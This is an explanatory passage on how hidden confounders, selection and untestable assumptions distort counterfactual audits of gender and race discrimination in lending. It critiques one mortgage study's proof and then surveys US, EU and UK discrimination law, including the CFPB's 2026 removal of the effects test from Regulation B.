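A missing covariate can also hide a direct effect. In the 2018 mortgages that Fang and colleagues studied, women had almost the same average credit score as men despite their lower incomes. If scores rise with income, a woman probably has a higher score than a man who earns the same. Suppose she scores 10 points higher, and the bank lends $500 more for each point but takes $5,000 off every woman's loan. The two amounts cancel, so an auditor who didn't have the credit scores would report a direct effect of zero.

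Coots and colleagues warn that the risk of leaving out a covariate is greater with online lenders, whose models may use thousands of them. Majumdar and colleagues avoid the problem in principle by taking the point of view of the lender, which knows what information it used. They acknowledge that an outside auditor might not know this, but they were in that position themselves because they analyzed public datasets.

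### A hidden cause that has nothing to do with gender

A hidden cause can distort the direct effect even if it is equally common among women and men. Suppose women save $20,000 and men save $30,000, and both add gifts from their families, which are the same on average for women and men. The bank lends three times a person's total savings, plus twice the gift, because it expects generous families to help again. The records show total savings but not gifts.

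To find the direct effect, the auditor compares a woman and a man with the same total savings.

| | Own savings | Family gift | Total savings | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Man | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $140,000 |

The bank seems to favor women by $20,000, although it ignores gender. Women save less on their own, so a woman with $40,000 must have received a larger gift than a man with the same amount. The audit would report a direct effect of −$20,000 and an indirect effect of $50,000, when the true figures are zero and $30,000. Its estimate of the total effect, $30,000, would still be correct.

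A complete copy of the lender's file would solve this problem if the lender alone set the loan terms, but borrowers influence them too. People whose families give them money might ask for larger loans, and the same error would then appear even if the lender didn't know about the gifts.

### When the records cover only approved loans

Estimates of the total effect can also be wrong, because loan terms exist only for people whose loans were approved. Suppose a bank interviews applicants and rates them from 0 to 3, but its loan records omit the ratings. Each rating is as common among women as among men and is unrelated to income. The bank approves men rated 1 or higher and women rated 2 or higher. It lends twice the applicant's income, plus $10,000 for each rating point, plus $5,000 if the applicant is a man. Women earn $50,000 on average and men earn $60,000.

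Among approved applicants, the average rating is 2.5 for women and 2 for men. The women's average loan is $125,000 and the men's is $145,000.

| Effect of changing approved women to men | True effect | Estimate from approved loans |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Direct | $5,000 | $0 |
| Indirect | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Because the bank holds women to a stricter standard, the women it approves have better ratings. Those ratings add $5,000 to their average loan, which offsets the $5,000 that the bank withholds from them. An auditor would therefore find no direct effect, even though the bank discriminates in both approvals and loan size. The estimate of the indirect effect would also be wrong if the bank accepted lower ratings from people with higher incomes, because income and ratings would then be related among approved borrowers.

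In the example, a third of the approved men also have a rating of 1. The bank would have rejected these men if they had been women, so they would have no loan terms as women to compare with their actual terms.

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes how researchers use the same pattern as evidence of discrimination. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, officials may be approving only exceptionally creditworthy Black applicants. Majumdar and colleagues (2026) say their audit doesn't cover discrimination that occurs before the parties agree on a loan, but this discrimination can also bias the effects they report.

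The Home Credit audit has a second selection problem, because dropping incomplete records removed about two-thirds of the borrowers in the public data. Some of the covariates are scores from outside sources, so the people dropped may have had thinner credit histories. If thin histories were more common among one sex, the remaining women and men may not be comparable.

A lender could reduce the distortion by recording the terms it considered for every applicant, including those it rejected. Coots and colleagues had such records for the online lender's applications from 2021 to 2023.

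### Averages and individual counterfactuals

The effect on an individual is harder to establish than the average effect. Suppose a bank's female borrowers are split evenly among loans of $100,000, $120,000 and $140,000, its male borrowers are split evenly among loans of $110,000, $130,000 and $150,000, and the two groups are otherwise alike. The next table shows two possibilities for what the women would have borrowed as men, in thousands of dollars.

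| Woman's loan | As a man, if ranks stay the same | Effect | As a man, if ranks change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | +10 | 150 | +50 |
| 120 | 130 | +10 | 110 | −10 |
| 140 | 150 | +10 | 130 | −10 |
| Mean effect | | +10 | | +10 |
| Median effect | | +10 | | −10 |

Both accounts fit the bank's records perfectly. They give the same mean effect, $10,000, but different effects for every woman and opposite signs for the median effect. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) gives the general rule that data can settle a counterfactual question only if every causal model that fits the data gives the same answer. Neither more data nor an experiment that randomly varied the gender on each application would show which account is correct, because each application would still get only one offer.

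The neural network in the lending audit assumes that changing an applicant's gender would not change their rank on each variable, given the earlier variables. This assumption is reasonable, but the audit reports medians, which depend on it in a way that means would not. Majumdar and colleagues state that hidden confounding would affect only their direct measures. It would not affect the mean total effect, but it could change the individual effects from which they calculate the median.

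Categorical variables such as job type add to the difficulty, because people with quite different personal factors can fall into the same category. *CausalProfiler* (2025) tested this type of network on randomly generated causal models with yes-or-no variables. In models with 10 to 15 variables, the network's mean squared error on counterfactual questions was 0.52, compared with 0.20 for a method based on diffusion models. With four categories per variable, the errors were closer, at 0.48 and 0.41. Both methods were designed for continuous variables, and *CausalProfiler* presents the results as a demonstration, not a final ranking. The results are still a reason for caution about an audit with many categorical covariates.

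### Interventional effects

Even the average direct effect needs an assumption that no experiment can test, because nobody lives as both a woman and a man. To estimate what a woman would borrow as a man with her own income, an auditor looks at men who have that income. This works only if her income as a woman provides no additional information about how much she would borrow as a man on any given income. Zhang, Shan and Li (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding*, call this assumption strong and untestable.

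Interventional effects avoid this assumption by using random draws instead of each person's own counterfactual covariates. For the direct effect, the auditor gives everyone an income drawn at random from women's incomes, then compares the average loan if the bank treats everyone as a man with the average if it treats everyone as a woman. At the second invented bank, where women earn an average of $50,000 and men $60,000, the direct effect is $12,000, as before. In general, the two kinds of effect can differ, and interventional effects need not add up to the average total effect.

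Interventional effects are most useful when gender affects something, such as career breaks, that affects both income and the loan. An auditor can then estimate these effects if the records include career breaks. Zhang and colleagues warn that the estimates can be biased if the records omit career breaks. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) likewise requires that no hidden confounder link the covariate to the outcome.

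### A study that claims to allow for hidden causes

Rajamanickam, who works at a credit union in New York State, claims that interventional effects do not need this last requirement. The study covers 89,465 applications for home loans in the state in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants, an observed gap of 7.5 percentage points. The method has three main steps:

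1. Fit a model that predicts denial from race, neighborhood and four financial covariates: the debt-to-income ratio, the loan-to-value ratio, income and credit score.
2. For the direct effect, draw finances at random from white applicants in similar neighborhoods, and compare the predicted denial rates for Black and white applicants with those finances.
3. For the indirect effect, compare the predicted denial rates for Black applicants when their finances come from Black applicants and when they come from white applicants.

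A further correction uses models of applicants' race and finances to protect the estimate against some errors in the first model. Using 30,000 of the applications, Rajamanickam estimates a total effect of 7.9 points, of which 1.9 are direct and 6.1 indirect (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The 95% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points.

Rajamanickam also reports an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away the direct effect. Adding 1.9 points to the white denial rate of 9.5% multiplies it by about 1.2, which gives an E-value of 1.68. For example, an unrecorded problem could account for the whole direct effect if it were 1.68 times as common among Black applicants and made denial 1.68 times as likely. Rajamanickam treats values well above 2 as a sign of robustness, and this result falls short of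 that. By the same formula, ratios of only about 1.1 could bring the lower end of the confidence interval to zero.

The E-value also misses hidden causes like the family gifts, which were equally common among women and men but still changed the direct effect by $20,000. Such a cause is associated with race or gender only when the auditor holds the covariates fixed, so a test based on its overall association would not detect it.

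#### The error in the proof

The study's causal graph allows inherited wealth and other hidden causes to affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. But its proof equates the share of Black applicants whom lenders would deny if all of them had high debts with the share whom lenders deny among those who actually have high debts.

Suppose half of the Black applicants in a neighborhood inherited wealth and half did not. The records don't show who did.

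| | Share with high debts | Share denied if debts are high |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited wealth | 20% | 20% |
| No inherited wealth | 80% | 40% |

If all of these applicants had high debts, lenders would deny 30% of them, the average of 20% and 40%. But 80% of those who actually have high debts inherited nothing, so lenders deny 36% of that group. The direct effect depends on the 30% rate, but the loan records show only the 36% rate. The two rates are equal if nothing unrecorded affects both debts and denials, which is the requirement Rajamanickam set out to remove.

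The errors for Black and white applicants may not cancel when the auditor compares the two groups, because their debts differ. *Nonparametric causal mediation analysis for stochastic interventional (in)direct effects* (2020), which extends the framework Rajamanickam uses, lists the missing requirement.

The study's argument that 1.9 points is a conservative lower limit on direct discrimination also fails. The study describes the finances Black applicants would have had if they were white as both lower and higher than random draws from white applicants' finances. Under its own assumptions, the two have the same distribution within each kind of neighborhood, so neither can be systematically higher.

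#### Credit scores estimated from the decision

The mortgage data contain no credit scores, so Rajamanickam estimated them from the interest rate for approved loans and from the lender's stated reason for each denial.

Credit scores estimated from lenders' stated denial reasons and loan prices partly reflect the decisions they are supposed to explain. Suppose a lender rejects a Black applicant out of prejudice and gives her credit history as the reason. The method assigns her a low score and then attributes the denial to that score. A lender that overcharges Black borrowers will also lower their estimated scores. Either way, direct discrimination can be counted in the indirect effect, of which Rajamanickam attributes 1.6 points to credit scores.

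The resulting error comes from the lender's decision, so it is not classical measurement error, although Rajamanickam describes it that way. Classical error would be unrelated to the decision and would probably make the indirect effect too small. The observed gap in denial rates is not in doubt, but splitting it shows only how much is associated with recorded and estimated finances, so the split can't establish how much direct discrimination there was.

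### Putting limits on hidden confounding

An auditor who can't rule out a hidden confounder can still calculate how much one of a given size would change the estimate. In the New York mortgages, the total effect on women's loans was about $30,000 and the direct effect about $7,000. Suppose lenders reduce a mortgage by $200 for every dollar a month the applicant owes on other debts. If women owed $35 a month more than men with the same recorded covariates, the extra debt would account for the entire direct effect.

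The auditor may not know the difference in debts but may be willing to set a limit on it, in either direction. The next table shows the resulting ranges, with the audit's medians treated as means.

| Largest difference in monthly debts | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $7,000 | $23,000 |
| $20 | $3,000 to $11,000 | $19,000 to $27,000 |
| $50 | −$3,000 to $17,000 | $13,000 to $33,000 |

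This is a simple sensitivity analysis. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) develops a more general version with neural networks that gives ranges for direct, indirect and spurious effects. The ranges are certain to contain the true effects only if the auditor allows for enough confounding. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) chooses a limit on the confounding by comparing the hidden confounder with recorded ones. For example, an auditor could check how much the direct effect changes when income is left out, then ask whether debts are likely to matter more than income.

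Researchers can handle selection in a similar way. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) draws the selection process as a causal graph, sets a limit on how strong selection can be, and calculates the range of values a fairness measure could take. It finds that many common measures are fragile.

Majumdar and colleagues point out that existing methods for limiting confounding either can't handle several loan terms at once or need special modeling assumptions. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses networks related to the one in the lending audit and lets the researcher set the strength of the confounding, but it covers only one cause and one outcome. For the mortgages, a simpler first step would be to repeat the audit with data from 2018 or later, which include the debt-to-income ratio. Because that ratio normally counts payments on the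 new loan, the auditor would need to subtract them first.

### Using proxies for a hidden confounder

Deconfounding models are meant to recover a single answer rather than the range that sensitivity analysis gives. *DeCaFlow* (Almodóvar, Javaloy and colleagues, 2025) extends the causal normalizing flow to data with hidden confounders. The auditor supplies a causal graph, and the model uses proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden confounders. Almodóvar and colleagues prove that whenever their model can determine the effect of an intervention, it can also determine the matching counterfactual. Majumdar and colleagues suggest using DeCaFlow in future audits.

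Suitable proxies may be hard to find. The method that Zhang and colleagues developed for average interventional effects shows what they involve. If family wealth is the hidden confounder, the auditor needs two proxies:

- One may affect savings but must have no effect of its own on the loan. Whether a person's parents paid for university might qualify, if the bank never asks.
- The other may affect the loan but must have no connection with savings except through family wealth. The amount a relative offers to guarantee might qualify.

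Each proxy must also vary enough to distinguish the levels of family wealth, so a proxy with only two possible answers isn't enough if wealth has three levels. The first proxy would probably have to come from outside the bank's records, because a lender could respond directly to anything on the application form. An auditor can't confirm from the data that a proxy meets these conditions.

DeCaFlow is also designed for continuous variables, and *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025) lists this kind of restriction as a limitation of such models. Many of the lending audit's covariates are categorical. Using DeCaFlow would therefore replace the assumption of no hidden confounders with assumptions about the causal graph, the proxies and the type of data.

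### What a trial by the lender could test

*A Causal Perspective on Loan Pricing* (2023) describes a problem with using past records to estimate the effects of interest rates. Lenders set past rates according to a policy, so customers who got different rates also differed in other ways. If a bank charges risky customers more, for example, they will default more often than other customers even if the higher rate has no effect on them. Lenders could avoid this problem by running the small trials that Majumdar and colleagues recommend and varying the loan terms at random. They could then estimate the effect of the terms by comparing repayment between large groups.

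However, a small trial could miss the effects that the audit predicts. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 3,500 borrowers on each set of terms to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3 fewer defaults per 100 loans predicted for men in German Credit. Detecting the change of about 0.2 per 100 predicted at Home Credit would take about 350,000 borrowers on each set of terms, more than the whole public dataset contains. A lender could test much larger changes in the terms with fewer borrowers, but that would test a different prediction.

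A trial that assigns loan terms at random also can't check the split between direct and indirect effects, because chance replaces the lender's usual decision. It measures only how borrowers respond to the terms. To test the direct effect, a lender would have to vary the gender on otherwise identical files and see what its own staff offer, as Brock and De Haas did with loan officers in Turkey.

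## What discrimination law counts

The direct effect only partly matches disparate treatment, and the indirect effect only partly matches disparate impact. Disparate treatment depends on the lender's reason for a decision, while disparate impact depends on a particular practice and whether the lender can justify it.

### Disparate treatment and the direct effect

Counterfactual audits resemble discrimination law most closely in cases of disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case, the US Supreme Court described the causal test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. An auditor who changes a borrower's gender and holds her income fixed does much the same. If a bank's written rule adds $5,000 to every man's loan, that direct effect is disparate treatment, even if the bank has nothing against women. Accurate statistics about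 men and women don't justify such a rule either. In 1978 the Court ruled against a Los Angeles employer that made women pay more into its pension plan because women live longer on average.

But a direct effect can appear without disparate treatment, for example when a bank lends people whatever they ask for and women ask for less than men with the same income.

Disparate treatment can also work through a covariate. If a bank's managers lend less to part-time workers in order to lend less to mothers, the audit would count the result as an indirect effect, even though the managers chose the rule because of gender. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, covers this case. The official commentary in CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) still treats a neutral criterion as unlawful if a lender designs or applies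 it as a proxy, intending to disadvantage a protected group.

The same commentary allows a statistically sound credit scoring system to use age, but no other protected trait. A lender that added gender to its model to correct an overestimate of women's risk would therefore break the rule, even though the correction would help women.

### Disparate impact and the indirect effect

Until July 2026, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, included an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. As the CFPB describes it, a practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, whatever the lender intended. The lender had a defense, which lawyers often call business necessity, if the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate impact.

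The old commentary used an example close to the subject of a gender audit. A bank that required a minimum income for an overdraft might reject more women than men, but it could probably keep the requirement if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness.

The first invented bank lends three times income, and the indirect effect on one woman's loan was $30,000. That figure doesn't measure whether the bank needs to rely on income so heavily. Suppose a rule that lent twice a person's income, plus an amount based on their record of paying rent, would predict repayment just as well and halve the gap. The bank might then lose a disparate-impact case. It might win if no alternative worked as well, even though the indirect effect would still be $30,000.

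A claimant also has to identify the policy that causes a disparity. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court held that a statistical disparity alone is not enough. The mortgage audit gives a single indirect effect for all its covariates together, so it does not identify a policy. A path-specific estimate for a single covariate would be more useful to a claimant, if the auditor could justify the extra assumptions.

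The disparity also does not have to be an effect of gender. If a bank lends more to older people and its male borrowers are older on average, the resulting gap is a spurious effect, but a court comparing how the practice affects women and men would count it.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The CFPB, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, removed the effects test from the regulation in a rule published on April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for such a test.

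The CFPB bases its case mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination against an applicant "on the basis of" sex or another protected trait. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's state of mind, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of a protected trait, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no similar phrase.

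The CFPB adds that disparate-impact liability may push lenders to take protected traits into account. A lender worried about a gap between groups might drop a useful policy or adjust its results by race or sex. The CFPB thinks this could conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics cite a Senate committee report on the 1976 amendments to the Act. According to the report, courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, following *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. The Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B at the time, relied on this history when it adopted the effects test. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) objects that the change would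 overturn five decades of agency interpretation. The CFPB replies that legislative history can't replace wording that Congress did not put in the Act.

Critics also rely on the Act's text. When setting punitive damages, a court must consider how far the lender's violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that this requirement may refer to degrees of intent, such as whether the lender acted deliberately or recklessly.

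Section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home lending, is the hardest provision for the CFPB to explain. It prohibits discrimination in loan terms "because of" sex and other traits. Like the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it does not mention effects, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it covers disparate impact.

The CFPB replies that the Court had other evidence in that case. Section 805 lets property appraisers consider factors other than protected traits, an exemption they would not need if the law banned only intentional discrimination. The exemptions in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act instead let lenders ask about or use traits such as age and marital status, which could otherwise be disparate treatment.

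This difference between the two laws may not be decisive. The CFPB acknowledges that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after it enacted section 805, so the original provision had no such clue. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two more have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds. None of the four courts closely analyzed the Act's wording.

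The change matters most for software that is never given an applicant's gender. If a model learns from past repayments to give less credit to people in mostly female occupations, it may be that no one intended occupation to serve as a proxy for gender. Critics told the CFPB that disparate impact is especially important for automated models because intent is hard to prove. The CFPB answered that intentional proxies remain unlawful, but this does not help a woman harmed by an unintentional one.

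### The court challenges

Plaintiffs in two lawsuits have asked federal courts to set the rule aside. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington, DC, on May 27, 2026. They argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority and did not follow proper procedure. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. The two sides are due to keep filing written arguments until January 12, 2027.

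The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second case in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). As of December 2026, lenders are working under the new rule while both challenges continue. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side in Washington to appeal and thinks the question will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

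Borrowers can sue a lender without waiting for these cases to end. The Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts, not agencies, have the final say on what a law means. So a woman could still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and argue that the CFPB has misread the Act. She would have a better chance in the western states covered by the Ninth Circuit, one of the appeals courts that accepted such claims.

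### Why a mortgage differs from a car loan

The employer in the earlier example pays a woman $50,000 and would pay her $60,000 for the same work if she were a man. A bank lends everyone three times their income for a home and half their income for a car. As a man, she could borrow $30,000 more for a home and $5,000 more for a car. Both differences are entirely indirect effects of gender through income.

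| Type of claim | Mortgage | Car loan from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment, federal law | Fair Housing Act and Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
| Disparate impact, federal law | Fair Housing Act | None under the CFPB's rule, though a court could disagree |
| Disparate impact, state law | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |

The woman could challenge the mortgage rule under the Fair Housing Act, and the bank would then have to defend its use of income. That act does not cover ordinary car loans. Under the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, she would have no claim over the car loan unless the bank had chosen its rule in order to lend women less.

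The CFPB notes that the Federal Reserve still has the power to write Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules for certain car dealers, so the CFPB's rule does not cover every car loan.

Federal agencies may also do little to enforce disparate impact where the law still recognizes it. A 2025 executive order made it US policy to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order cannot overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act, but it makes private lawsuits and state enforcement more important.

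### State law

By contrast, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, summarizes the association's account of the rule:

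- A claimant can rely on national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants.
- The claimant does not have to show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful.
- In home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory method would achieve the same goal.

If this account is right, a claimant in New Jersey might not need a counterfactual audit to show a disparity, but a lender might still want one to find which of its practices contributes most to it.

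The association argues that the surest way for a lender to avoid liability would be to consider race in its decisions, which federal law forbids. The CFPB has a similar worry about disparate impact in general. But a lender can often reduce a gap without using anyone's race or sex, for example by counting part-time earnings in full for every applicant. The dispute is partly about whether a lender may choose a neutral rule because it narrows a gap. No judge had ruled on the association's claims when Romero reported on them the day after the filing.

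### When closing the gap uses gender

Some remedies for a total effect would themselves be disparate treatment. The first invented bank could remove the effect only by using a woman's gender to calculate her loan. Majumdar and colleagues propose giving men the terms they would have had as women, which has the same legal problem.

US law used to make an exception that let for-profit lenders set up special purpose credit programs for women if they would probably not get the credit otherwise, or would get it on worse terms. The CFPB's 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using sex, race, color or national origin to decide who is eligible for such programs, but makes no similar change for nonprofit or government programs.

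### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU and UK

European lawyers also use the terms "direct" and "indirect", but they define them differently from auditors. Directive 2004/113/EC, the EU law on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services, defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favorably on grounds of sex than another person in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving a legitimate aim. The UK's Equality Act 2010 defines both terms similarly, with an exception for a neutral practice that is a "proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

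Under the directive, treating women less favorably because of pregnancy or maternity is also direct discrimination. If a bank lends less to women on maternity leave, an auditor who treats the leave as a covariate would report an indirect effect, while an EU court could find direct discrimination.

In a British case, the council in Eastleigh let people of state pension age swim free at its pool, when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. In a causal graph, his sex affected the price through his pension status, a covariate. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled in 1990 that this was direct discrimination, because he would have swum free if he had been a woman. The council's aim of helping people with less money was not a defense.

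Under this reasoning, using a covariate related to gender is not always direct discrimination. The council's rule had sex built into it because pension age depended on sex by law. A rule based on income would normally be a matter of indirect discrimination, because income does not depend on sex in that way.

A UK claimant alleging indirect discrimination does not have to explain why a practice disadvantages one group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants were less likely to pass a test they needed for promotion, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to find the reason. A woman challenging a bank's income rule would similarly not have to establish how much of the pay gap came from employers' discrimination and how much from women's choices. The bank could still defend the rule as a proportionate way of making sure borrowers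 can repay.

The woman with the car loan would therefore be in a stronger position in the UK or the EU than under the CFPB's reading of US law. She could make the bank justify lending applicants half their income, but she might well lose if income predicts repayment and no fairer method works as well.

### The EU AI Act and credit scoring

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except for systems that detect fraud. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Lenders must assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it to evaluate individuals.

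Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, with a latest start date of December 2, 2027 for credit scoring. Either way, suppliers will have to look for bias, but the Act gives no formula for measuring it and does not require them to calculate a total, direct or indirect effect.
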